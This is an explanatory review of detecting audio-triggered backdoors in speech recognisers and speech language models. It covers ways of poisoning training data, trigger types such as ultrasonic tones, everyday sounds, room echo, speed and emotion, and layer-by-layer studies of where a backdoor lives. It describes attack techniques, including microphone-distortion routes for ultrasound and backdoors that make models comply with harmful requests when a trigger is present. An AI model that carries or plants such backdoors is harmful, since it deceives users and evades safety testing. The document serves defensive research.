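# Detecting audio-triggered backdoors in speech models by inspecting their internals

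## What is a backdoored speech model, and what does inspecting it from inside involve?

A speech model is a neural network that takes recorded sound as input and produces text, a label or an action. Speech recognisers turn speech into text, speech-command classifiers pick one word from a short list, and speech language models respond to written instructions about a recording. A backdoor is a rule learned in training that makes the model produce an output or action chosen by an attacker (the payload) when the input has a particular property (the trigger), and behave normally otherwise. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives much the same definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and lists audio among the kinds of data on which such attacks have worked.

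Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, built a backdoor into a speech language model that they trained to transcribe audiobook readings. In about 5% of the training recordings, they repeatedly laid the click of a typewriter key over the speech and replaced the true transcript with "This is a malicious sentence." Transcription needed repeated clicks, but one click was enough for the other tasks they tried, such as recognising emotion. A training recording that contains the trigger and has the payload as its label is called poisoned. The finished model transcribed ordinary speech correctly, but when a test recording contained the clicks, it wrote the malicious sentence 99.2% of the time.

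The typewriter click works better as a teaching example than as a guide to how hard the problem can get, because few phone calls have a typewriter in the background. A trigger may also be a word, a speaking rate or one person's voice.

### From waveform to transcript

A recording enters the model as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second. One click lasts 220 milliseconds, or about 3,500 measurements. Many models then compute a spectrogram, which gives the sound's energy at each frequency in each short slice of time. On a spectrogram, a click is a brief streak across many frequencies. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, starts from a spectrogram. WavLM, the Microsoft model that Fortier and colleagues used in their main experiment, instead applies learned filters directly to the waveform.

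The audio encoder then turns the sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every fiftieth of a second in both Whisper and WavLM. Each of the encoder's layers rewrites the whole sequence, mixing in information from other moments of the recording. The numbers that a layer computes while the model processes an input are its activations. They change with the recording, while the weights are set during training and stay the same for every recording. WavLM Large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so ten seconds of speech produce some 12 million activations in the encoder alone. A single click spans about eleven vectors per layer, although the later layers can spread its influence over the entire recording.

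The two main designs differ in what follows the encoder. In a speech recogniser such as Whisper, a text decoder takes the encoder's vectors and produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The decoder has its own activations, a vector at each layer for each token. In a speech language model, a connector maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of a language model, which receives them together with a written instruction, such as "transcribe this", and generates the answer. The model with the typewriter backdoor uses this second design, with a small convolutional network connecting WavLM to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. In this design, an auditor can record activations in the encoder, at the connector's output, and in the language model, where audio and text are part of the same sequence.

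The model computes its transcript from its activations, so if the same sentence yields one transcript with clicks and another without, the activations must differ at some stage between the audio and the transcript. This is why internal inspection might reveal a backdoor. It means looking for one with access to the weights, the activations or the gradients (how much the output would change if a given number inside the model or its input changed slightly). However, the auditor does not know about the click and has no recording that contains it. On clean recordings the rule is inactive, and the activations may show little sign of it.

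### How a backdoor gets in, and why accuracy tests miss it

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the training data, the weights or the network's architecture. Poisoning the data is the most common method in the research literature.

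Planting a backdoor takes a fair amount of poisoned data, at least in the published speech attacks. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) used everyday sounds as triggers and, like Fortier and colleagues, poisoned 5% of the samples, with a success rate near 100%. The typewriter experiment used a 360-hour portion of LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, so 5% is roughly eighteen hours of poisoned audio. Someone who reviewed the training data might well notice that, but an organisation that downloads only the finished model can't review the data.

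An attacker can also plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular use. Companies often leave this training to someone else. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, tampered with the fine-tuning of two speech recognisers so that one person's natural voice became the trigger, and needed as little as two minutes of real audio from that person. A third route is through a reused component. Developers of speech language models routinely combine an encoder from one source with a language model from another. Fortier and colleagues warn that such a component may already contain a backdoor, although in their own tests the backdoor usually stopped working when the component was moved into a cleanly trained system.

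Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test recordings do not contain the trigger. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal poisoning attacks meant to degrade a model's overall performance. A backdoor has little effect on those metrics. The model with the typewriter backdoor made 2.1 errors per hundred words on clean speech, compared with 2.5 for the same system without poisoning. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for classifiers of ten spoken commands. Clean models averaged 83.4% accuracy, and models with two kinds of backdoor averaged 83.2% and 83.6%. The backdoored models gave the attacker's label on nearly 99% of triggered inputs.

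### Three questions an auditor can ask

Xu and colleagues distinguish backdoor detection at the level of the model, the training set and the individual input. Each level calls for different evidence.

| Question | What the auditor must hold | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | The weights; usually some clean recordings; for some methods, trusted reference models | A rule that no clean recording activates and no search happens to find |
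| Is this training set poisoned? | The training recordings with their labels, and a model trained on them | A backdoor that someone put into the weights without touching the data |
| Is this input triggered? | The deployed model, and clean recordings to show what normal behaviour looks like | A trigger that nobody has used yet |

For the typewriter model, the dataset question is about finding the 5% of training recordings that contain clicks, either before or after training. The input question comes up when the system is in use and receives a recording with clicks. The model question comes up before deployment, when the auditor has the weights but no recording with clicks.

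Xu and colleagues consider the model question harder than the others but also more useful. An input detector has to run on every recording for as long as the system is in service, whereas a model needs checking only once. TrojAI also chose the model question, because organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories with little or no view of the training data, and so can examine only the finished model. Where the training set is available, the dataset question is also relevant to internal inspection. Activation clustering, one of the best-known internal inspection methods, groups training examples by their activations in the hope that the poisoned ones form a separate group.

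Auditors also differ in how much access they have. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a defence white-box if it needs both the training data and the model's internals, gray-box if it needs the internals but not the data, and black-box if it uses only outputs. Their own detector is black-box and addresses the input question. An auditor who has only a downloaded model has gray-box access.

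Trusted reference models are harder to obtain than clean recordings. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, and degrades badly on large, complex ones. To build their own references, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models per task. This is feasible for a classifier of one-second commands, but seems impractical as a routine check for a recogniser with a billion parameters. It is more realistic to ask for a single trusted model of the same design, perhaps the public version the supplier started from.

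NIST cites a result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns by accident but an attacker could still exploit. Speech models have similar oddities. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model built on Whisper's encoder. They passed the vectors from intermediate encoder layers directly to the later stages, skipping the layers in between. The phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of 400 recordings, regardless of the speaker's language. They suspect the model memorised the sentence from a dataset of emotional speech. An auditor looking for a fixed malicious sentence would find this one and have to work out that probably nobody planted it.

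Few backdoor defences are designed for speech models. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a gap in defences for speech recognition, and most of the defences that NIST surveys target image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. Much of what an auditor can try on a speech model is therefore adapted from methods built for other kinds of models.

### Probes and patching

Researchers often study activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose a label. Glazer and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over time and trained probes on 2,000 recordings to predict the speaker's gender. The best probe, at layer 25 of the 32 in Whisper's encoder, was right 94.6% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, was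 right only 87.8% of the time when asked, so the activations held more information about gender than the model's answers showed.

A probe can extract information that the model may not use, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Suppose a probe for backdoors can tell recordings that contain a click from quiet ones. An encoder without a backdoor might allow that too, since Glazer and colleagues could separate clean from noisy recordings with 90% accuracy in an ordinary Whisper model. Detecting the click would therefore not show whether the model has learned a rule that the click triggers.

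A probe also needs labelled examples, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot collect any. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that may offer a way around this. The researchers took a text model with a backdoor and built a probe from the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts. The prompts could be as generic as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. None of them contained the trigger, yet the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. The result is for text, though, and the probe only classifies inputs, so someone still has to supply a triggered input for it to flag.

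Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause an output. The auditor runs the model on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another run or another model, and checks whether the output changes. Glazer and colleagues used it on sentences in which Whisper had replaced an unexpected word with a likelier one, such as transcribing "white lice" as "white rice". Whisper made 153 such errors on 700 sentences. Patching in activations from a recording of white noise, at suitable points in the encoder, restored the spoken word in 130 of them. This was surprising because researchers had generally thought that the encoder handled sound and the decoder handled context. With the typewriter backdoor, an auditor could copy activations from a clean recording into the run on the same recording with the click added, one layer at a time, and see where the malicious sentence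 disappears. This would locate the backdoor within the model, but the auditor would already need to have the click.

### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For transcription Fortier and colleagues counted only exact matches with the target sentence, so their 99.2% is a strict figure. (They call it "attack effectiveness rate", because ASR, the usual abbreviation, also stands for automatic speech recognition.)

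False positive rate has two meanings in this field. For a backdoor, it is the share of untriggered inputs that still produce the payload. Krčo and colleagues report rates of 1.7% for Whisper-medium and 0% for Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser, with attack success rates of 90.2% and 97.0%. For a detector, it is the share of clean models, recordings or inputs that the detector wrongly flags.

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct one. A rate of 2.5% means about one error in forty words.

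AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored case higher than a random clean one. If a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

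Even a detector with a high AUC needs a suitable threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector flags two of the three backdoored models and one of the three clean ones. Most available models are presumably clean, so false positives can far outnumber correct detections. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false positive rate will flag about fifty clean models for every backdoored one, even if it catches every backdoor.

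## Which sounds can act as hidden triggers?

The kind of trigger an auditor searches for limits which backdoors the search can find. For example, an auditor might use gradients to search for a short sound that turns any transcript malicious when added to the recording. This search could find the typewriter click but not a backdoor that responds to fast speech, because adding a sound cannot make the speaker talk faster.

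Researchers who design attacks usually sort triggers by how the attacker makes them. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates perturbation triggers, such as noise or music laid over the speech, from component triggers, which change the speech's own pitch, timbre or rhythm. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) makes nearly the same division. Sorting triggers by what a detector would have to recover is more useful to an auditor.

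| Trigger | Examples | What a detector would have to recover |
|---|---|---|
| An added signal | Ultrasonic tone, click, birdsong, background noise | One waveform, or any member of a family of similar sounds |
| A word or phoneme pattern | A name, a rare word | A piece of language, whoever says it and in whatever accent |
| A transformation of the whole recording | Speed, pitch, emotion, accent, room echo | An operation, which changes every recording differently |
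| A speaker's identity | One person's natural voice | The range of voices that activate the backdoor |

Some attacks fit more than one of these groups. One of the two attacks in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) raises the pitch of a whole recording to hide a short high-pitched signal inside it.

### Tones above human hearing

In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Conti and colleagues used a 21 kHz sine wave as the trigger, just above the roughly 20 kHz limit of human hearing. They added it to one-second recordings from Speech Commands, a public dataset of single spoken words, and relabeled those recordings "off" in a ten-word version of the task and "on" in a thirty-word version. The tone lasted from 20 milliseconds to the full second.

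They trained two convolutional networks, with about 285,000 and 6 million weights, and an LSTM (a network that processes the sound in order) with about 181,000. In most of the experiments on the convolutional networks, they poisoned at most 80 recordings, which is 0.59% of the training data for ten words and 0.21% for thirty, far below the 5% in the typewriter experiment. With long tones, the attack still succeeded at or close to 100% of the time. Short tones worked less well, unless the attacker split them into five brief pulses spread across the second. The LSTM was harder to backdoor, even with more poisoned recordings. Clean accuracy barely changed for the small convolutional network and fell by at most 1.6 percentage points for the large one.

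The attack was probably easier because the clean recordings had practically nothing above 8 kHz. Speech Commands has a sampling rate of 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), too low for a 21 kHz tone, so Koffas and colleagues first converted the recordings to 44.1 kHz. Conversion doesn't create high frequencies, so the network only had to learn that any energy above 8 kHz meant "off". Recordings originally made at 44.1 kHz would have more sound in that range.

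They also put the small convolutional network into an Android app and played the one-second tone aloud from a laptop and from home cinema speakers. In a silent room, the laptop triggered the backdoor reliably only when the phone was right beside it, while the speakers triggered it more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away. When somebody said a command word at the same time, the speech drowned out the tone. An attacker with this equipment could therefore insert a command while nobody was talking, but would struggle to change one that somebody was saying.

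### What gets through the front end

Sampling at a given rate can capture frequencies up to half that rate. At 44.1 kHz the limit is 22.05 kHz, so the 21 kHz tone survives. Whisper's default rate is 16 kHz, according to Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, which puts its limit at 8 kHz. A proper converter first applies a low-pass filter that removes everything above the limit, and the tone is gone before the model receives anything. (A trace might remain. At high volume Koffas and colleagues could hear a slight click where the tone began, and any tone that starts abruptly spreads a little energy into lower frequencies.)

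Without the filter, the 21 kHz tone reappears at 5 kHz, an effect known as aliasing. Samples at 16 kHz are 1/16,000 of a second apart. In that time a 21 kHz tone completes 21/16 = 1.3125 cycles, and a 5 kHz tone completes 5/16 = 0.3125 cycles. The difference is one full cycle, after which a wave returns to the same value, so the two tones produce identical samples. Anyone who played back the 16 kHz file would hear the 5 kHz tone too.

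Ultrasound can also get past a good filter if the microphone shifts it downwards first. The output of an ideal microphone is proportional to the sound pressure *s*. A real one adds some distortion, which to a first approximation is a small term in *s*²:

output = *a*·*s* + *b*·*s*²

If *s* is the sum of two tones, squaring it multiplies one cosine by the other, and 2·cos(*x*)·cos(*y*) = cos(*x* − *y*) + cos(*x* + *y*), so the output contains a new tone at the difference between the two frequencies. If 30 kHz and 35 kHz tones, both inaudible, play together, the microphone also produces a faint 5 kHz tone. This happens before sampling, so the filter removes the ultrasound but leaves the 5 kHz tone. A single steady 21 kHz tone doesn't produce an audible tone this way, because squaring it yields only a constant and a 42 kHz tone.

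Koffas and colleagues deliberately avoided using microphone distortion. Bartolini and colleagues describe an attack by Zheng and others that relies on it. The poisoned recordings in that attack contain the sound a microphone would pick up when the attacker later plays ultrasonic signals nearby, but no ultrasound.

In all of these cases, the model only receives audio at its own sampling rate. An auditor of Whisper therefore only needs to search frequencies up to 8 kHz, because the front end lets nothing higher through. If a 21 kHz tone arrives as a 5 kHz tone, the search can find it at 5 kHz, and if the filter removes the tone, the attack fails. For a system that accepts 44.1 kHz audio, the search has to extend to 22.05 kHz. Koffas and colleagues point out that some public speech-to-text services accept such rates, although they usually recommend 16 kHz.

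Feature extraction can narrow the search further. The networks in the ultrasound experiments took as input 40 frequency bands computed every 10 milliseconds, or about 4,000 numbers for a second of sound instead of 44,100. An auditor could search those 4,000 numbers directly, but might find a pattern that no real sound would produce.

A search for triggers should still include very quiet sounds. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) describes triggers that are fainter than the background noise but that ordinary phones and laptops can play. On models that recognise wake words and speakers, these triggers succeeded 98.2% of the time when the attacker inserted them digitally and 81.0% of the time when they were played over the air.

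### Everyday sounds

An attacker can also pick a sound that people hear but don't notice. Xin and colleagues point out that if the trigger is a natural sound, the real sound can set off the backdoor with no attacker present. That might suit an attacker who only wants to cause confusion, but it also gives the victim a chance of discovering the backdoor by accident.

Bartolini and colleagues tested everyday sounds as triggers on Whisper Tiny, a version of Whisper with 39 million weights. In their scenario, a laboratory fine-tunes Whisper to control a robotic vehicle, using a dataset that an attacker has put online. Seven volunteers each recorded 100 instructions, and copies with added industrial and laboratory noise brought the training set to 1,700 recordings. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm, with two or three beeps. To poison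 a recording, the researchers attached a trigger to its start or end and added a command such as "turn left" or "move forward and stop" to the transcript. The model learned to transcribe the real instruction and add a command that nobody had spoken.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 85 recordings, the attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the trigger came before or after speech. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point, and sometimes fell. When the hydraulic lift sound was played alone, the attack succeeded barely 60% of the time. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the sound was too similar to the industrial noise in the training set, some of which had an empty transcript. If so, the backdoor depended on the model distinguishing the trigger from noise it had learned to ignore, and its activations should differ between the two.

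Each sound had 8 to 12 different recordings, so there was no single correct waveform for a detector to reconstruct. This may help the auditor, since finding any one of several horns would be enough. But a search might instead find a sound that activates the backdoor and is nothing like a horn. The auditor would then know that something was wrong without knowing which sound to warn people about.

Bartolini and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no access to the model. Silero VAD, a voice activity detector, scores short chunks of audio for the presence of speech, and the defence discards chunks with low scores. It almost eliminated the attacks that used the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. It worked least well against a car horn straight after speech, where the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. The researchers guess that the speech just before the horn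 raised its score, because Silero takes earlier chunks into account.

### Spoken words

There is little published evidence on spoken words as triggers for speech models, although they seem an obvious choice and attacks on text models have used keywords for years. In Krčo and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks, the keyword triggers come from attacks on text models, while the audio attacks use added sounds, altered speech and room acoustics.

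The closest recent work, *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026), reverses the roles by using noise as the trigger and a word as the payload. *GhostWord* laid about 400 milliseconds of faint noise exactly over one word in a training recording and changed only that word in the transcript. A recogniser trained on such recordings writes "allowed" wherever the noise occurs, even if the speaker said "denied". The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on average across four recognisers, including two sizes of Whisper, and recordings in English and Lithuanian.

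*GhostWord* avoids the identical transcripts that can expose many earlier attacks, including the poisoned recordings used to train the typewriter model. Each of its poisoned transcripts is an ordinary sentence with one wrong word, and an attacker can pair different noises with different words. Nafez and colleagues also adapted four defences from classification, which try to suppress a backdoor during or after training. These defences reduced the attack's average success rate to 29.1%, but they raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%, which few users would accept.

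A real spoken-word trigger would call for a different kind of search. Two people saying the same word produce quite different waveforms, so a gradient search for one added sound would at best find one rendition of the word. Brute force looks more promising, at least for a speech recogniser, because the auditor knows the correct output. A speech synthesiser could read out the 20,000 most common words in a few voices, and a program could check the transcripts. This becomes impractical if the trigger is a combination of words, since 20,000 words make 400 million ordered pairs, and it misses nonsense syllables.

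If a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a separate language model, a keyword backdoor could be in the language model instead. The recogniser would then work correctly, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor.

### Changes to the whole recording

An added trigger turns a recording *x* into *x* + *t*, with the same *t* each time. A change of volume turns it into *α*·*x*, and a change of speed stretches or compresses it in time. With either change, the difference between the original and changed versions varies from recording to recording, so a method that looks for one fixed *t* fails because there is no such *t* to find.

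Some of these transformations are still easy to search because they have few settings. Speed is a single number, and an auditor could play a few hundred clean recordings at twenty speeds in an afternoon. The difficulty is thinking to test speed and every other transformation like it. Emotion and accent are harder to search because no simple formula turns a calm voice into an angry one. The auditor would need a speech synthesis or voice conversion model, and could test only the emotions and accents that model can produce.

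The echo of a particular room can also act as a trigger, as *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows. Sound reaches a microphone both directly and after bouncing off the walls, and the room impulse response is a list of numbers describing the strength and delay of those echoes. Convolving clean speech with this list (adding up delayed and scaled copies of the speech) makes it sound as if it had been recorded in that room. Chen and colleagues estimated the response from general information about the room, such as its size and wall materials, and used it to poison the training data. The attacker could then activate the backdoor by speaking in the room. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time for speech commands and more than 97% for speaker recognition, at distances of more than five metres.

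In principle, an auditor could use gradients to search for an impulse response, much as for an added sound. Half a second of echo at 16 kHz is 8,000 numbers. But Chen and colleagues poisoned only recordings from one source class, so that the backdoor would not activate for everyone who used the room. A search would therefore miss the backdoor if it tested the right echo on recordings from the wrong class.

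According to *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, such triggers are hard to notice because pitch, timbre and rhythm already vary so much in any speech dataset. Louder noise triggers succeed more often but are easier to spot. Huang and colleagues, however, expect that a defender who has the training data and checks it with a pitch tracker or a speaker verification model could still find the altered recordings.

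Most of this work studies small classifiers. *SPBA* (2025) does too, and it uses a speech language model to generate triggers with different timbres and emotions. In nearly all of this work, the attacker has to alter the audio to use the backdoor, for example with a voice converter. Krčo and colleagues removed that requirement by using a person's natural voice as the trigger.

### Five triggers in speech language models

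*Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025; later published at AAAI 2026) compares several kinds of trigger on three larger speech language models, MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The backdoored model is meant to refuse harmful spoken requests as usual, but comply when the trigger is present. Because the payload is a change in behaviour, an auditor has no fixed sentence to look for.

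Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 harmful requests in nine categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. They put a trigger into 5% of the training examples and paired those with harmful answers. They also mixed in 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations to preserve the models' normal abilities. The table gives averages over the three models, without a defence and with each of the two defences they tried.

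| Trigger | Attack success rate | With voice activity detection | With Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0% |

Without the trigger, the models with speed, emotion or noise backdoors still refused at least 99% of harmful requests on average. These backdoors also worked on three other collections of harmful requests, with average success rates above 90%. Emotion needed the least poisoning, with a success rate above 90% when 3% of the training examples contained the trigger.

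The accent result is weaker than its average suggests. MiniCPM-o complied with 78.2% of accented requests, Qwen2.5-Omni with 40.7% and Qwen2-Audio with 34.3%. On AdvBench, one of the other collections, the three models complied with 53.0% of accented requests but refused only 54.7% of unaccented ones. An ordinary safety test would detect this failure to refuse almost half of requests without the trigger, so it was hardly a hidden backdoor.

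Voice activity detection removes the parts of a recording that are not speech, so it nearly eliminated the noise trigger. Fast speech is still speech, so the speed trigger kept a success rate of 95% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 100% on MiniCPM-o. The drop to 55% on Qwen2-Audio is harder to explain, but cutting out pauses may have changed the rhythm that this model had learned to respond to.

Fine-Mixing combines the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean one to try to dilute the backdoor. It requires a trusted model of the same design but no knowledge of the trigger. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut the attack success rate to 0% for both the emotion and noise triggers, and the model still refused every untriggered harmful request. On MiniCPM-o, the noise trigger's success rate was still 92.8%. After Fine-Mixing, Qwen2.5-Omni began to hallucinate and give irrelevant answers, and its refusal rate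 on untriggered requests fell to between 0.1% and 22%. The low attack success rates for that model are therefore weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, and they pull down the averages in the last column.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether someone watching the training would notice the poisoning. They compared the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of each poisoned run with that of a clean run. The curves were so similar that they consider the attack hard to detect this way. The curves are better evidence for this than the two accompanying statistics, which measure how much the gap between the runs fluctuates and would give a perfect score to any constant gap, however large. Together, the statistics imply average gaps from 0.03 to 1.3, usually with the poisoned run lower. A company that unknowingly trains on poisoned data has no clean run to compare against.

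### Why did volume fail?

Volume never exceeded 6.2% on any of the three models in the main test, whatever the poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that audio encoders are less sensitive to volume than to other properties of speech, which is plausible. If the encoder discards volume, then volume can't trigger anything that comes after it, and an auditor could drop it from the search, just as an auditor of Whisper can drop ultrasound because of the sampling rate.

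The numbers fit the idea that the models could not perceive the trigger. The poisoned examples would then look like ordinary harmful requests paired with the wrong answer, and training on them would teach the model to comply occasionally, with or without the change in volume. The volume-poisoned models did become worse at refusing untriggered requests. Their refusal rate averaged 89.6%, compared with at least 98.9% for each of the other four triggers.

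The loudness trigger may have failed for other reasons. If the software rescales every recording to a common level before the encoder receives it, the trigger is lost and we can't conclude anything about the encoder from the result. The change in loudness may also have been too small. Lin and colleagues define it as multiplication by a factor but don't give the factor in the main text, and a rule that separates a whisper from a shout might fail for a difference of 20%. A less convincing explanation is that the model learned to ignore loudness because its training recordings varied in loudness. Those recordings also vary in speed, and speed worked as a trigger every time.

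Even if the encoder ignores volume now, further training could change that, particularly if the attacker trains the encoder too. A failed attack shows that this training run did not produce the rule, but the model may still encode volume. A more direct test would be to play the same recordings to the model at several volumes and train a linear probe at each layer to tell the volumes apart. If the probe failed from the first layer onwards, the front end would probably be removing the information. If it succeeded in the encoder but failed in the language model, the information would be getting lost after the encoder. If it succeeded everywhere, auditors would have to keep volume on their list of possible triggers. Lin and colleagues did not run such a test, and leave the internal mechanisms of these triggers to future work.

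## Which part of a speech language model carries the backdoor?

Training a probe at each layer would show where a model loses track of volume. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, first posted in October 2025 and presented at the speech conference Interspeech in 2026, Fortier and colleagues studied a similar question for a backdoor that works. They took apart the typewriter-click model to find out whether the encoder, the connector or the language model carried the backdoor. An auditor who knew this would know which activations to record and which weights to check first.

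### Poisoning one part at a time

In the full attack, Fortier and colleagues trained all three components on poisoned data. They fine-tuned only the top 15 of WavLM Large's 24 layers and trained all three layers of the connector. They kept TinyLlama's own weights fixed and trained only its adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's calculations. A "poisoned language model" in these experiments is therefore an ordinary TinyLlama with poisoned adapters.

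They planted a separate backdoor for each of four tasks. The transcription payload was the malicious sentence. For emotion they used CREMA-D, a set of recordings in which 91 actors read the same 12 sentences in six emotions, and the payload was "angry". For gender and age they used VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity speech, and the payloads were "female" for gender and 25 for age. They poisoned 7.5% of the data for these three tasks and made the click as loud as the speech. The attack succeeded 93.7% of the time for emotion, 94.4% for gender and 94.2% for age.

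For transcription, Fortier and colleagues repeated the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, or about nine times in a ten-second recording. They explain that a single click affects only the output near it, so it can't replace a whole transcript. For emotion, where the label summarises the entire recording, repeating the click lowered the success rate by about 10%, perhaps because the model began to treat the clicks as noise.

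They then ran three experiments on the transcription and emotion backdoors. The first tested whether one clean component could protect the model. They took that component from a system trained on clean data, froze it, and trained the other two on poisoned data. The second tested whether one component could carry the backdoor alone. They trained only that component on poisoned data and kept the other two clean and frozen. The third simulated a developer downloading a poisoned component. They took one component from the fully poisoned model, froze it, and trained the rest of the system on clean data.

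| Experiment | Poisoned part | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| One part kept clean | Connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| | Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| | Encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| One part poisoned alone | Encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| | Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| | Language model | 0% | 57.1% |
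| Poisoned part reused in a clean system | Encoder | 0% | 63.5% |
| | Connector | 0% | 19.1% |
| | Language model | 0% | 17.2% |

Keeping one component clean lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points in every case, even when that component was the encoder. So a clean encoder must pass on enough information about the click for the later components to learn the rule.

The encoder was the only component that could carry both backdoors almost at full strength. The 95.9% for transcription is surprising because the connector and language model in that system had never been trained to produce the malicious sentence in response to a click. The simplest explanation is that the encoder had learned to turn a recording full of clicks into vectors like those for somebody saying "This is a malicious sentence", which the other components then transcribed correctly. Fortier and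 colleagues did not test this, but comparing those vectors with the ones for a real recording of the sentence would be an easy way to do so. If this explanation is right, an auditor who inspected only the language model would find nothing wrong with it.

The language model could not learn the transcription backdoor by itself. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this is because it turns information about speech into text rather than adding new information. The connector, by contrast, transforms the encoder's output and so can add information to it. With a clean encoder, the connector and language model together reached 91.0%, compared with 59.0% for the connector alone. The language model can apparently help once the connector has learned to make the click prominent.

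Text models learn backdoors readily, so the 0% does not show that language models resist them. Here the attacker could change only the adapters of a small model, and the click had to reach those adapters through two components that had not been trained on it.

The emotion figures are harder to interpret. "Angry" is one of six labels, so even a model without a backdoor will sometimes choose it by mistake, and Fortier and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model labels recordings with clicks as angry. The 19.1% and 17.2% in the last two rows are close to one in six and may just reflect such mistakes, but 57.1% and 63.5% are probably too high for that. Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because the test set contained only about nine actors and accuracy on clean recordings ranged from 46.4% to 70.6% across the poisoned systems, against 61.2% for the original. The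 system with a clean connector had the lowest accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test might have revealed that something was wrong with it.

### Why did the reused encoder usually fail?

The reuse experiment most closely matches what developers of speech language models do, and its results are mostly reassuring. Only the emotion backdoor survived, and only in the encoder. The gender and age attacks failed when Fortier and colleagues reused encoders with those backdoors.

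An encoder poisoned alone produced the malicious sentence 95.9% of the time, but a reused one never did. The results differ because of what each encoder was trained with. When Fortier and colleagues poisoned the encoder alone, it learned to produce vectors that one particular connector and language model would turn into the malicious sentence, and they tested it with that same connector and language model. The reused encoder had been trained alongside a poisoned connector and poisoned adapters, which the imaginary developer then replaced. An attacker who knows that the victim will plug the encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest is closer to the 95.9% case. Fortier and colleagues also didn't try to design a backdoor that survives retraining, so the reuse experiment is little evidence about an attacker who does.

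Clean training doesn't always remove a backdoor from a larger model either. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned two of their speaker-triggered models on clean recordings from the European Parliament. The backdoor's success rate on Whisper-medium fell to 2.3% or less. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the average over two target speakers fell only from about 46% to 32%.

### Measuring the shift

To find out where the reused backdoors stopped working, Fortier and colleagues measured how far the click moved the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each recording. They took 100 test recordings for each task and made two versions of each, with and without the trigger. They put both versions through the system with the reused encoder and recorded the embeddings at the encoder's output and again at the connector's output. They then compared the two versions by cosine similarity:

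cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the clean and triggered versions, and |*u*| and |*v*| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

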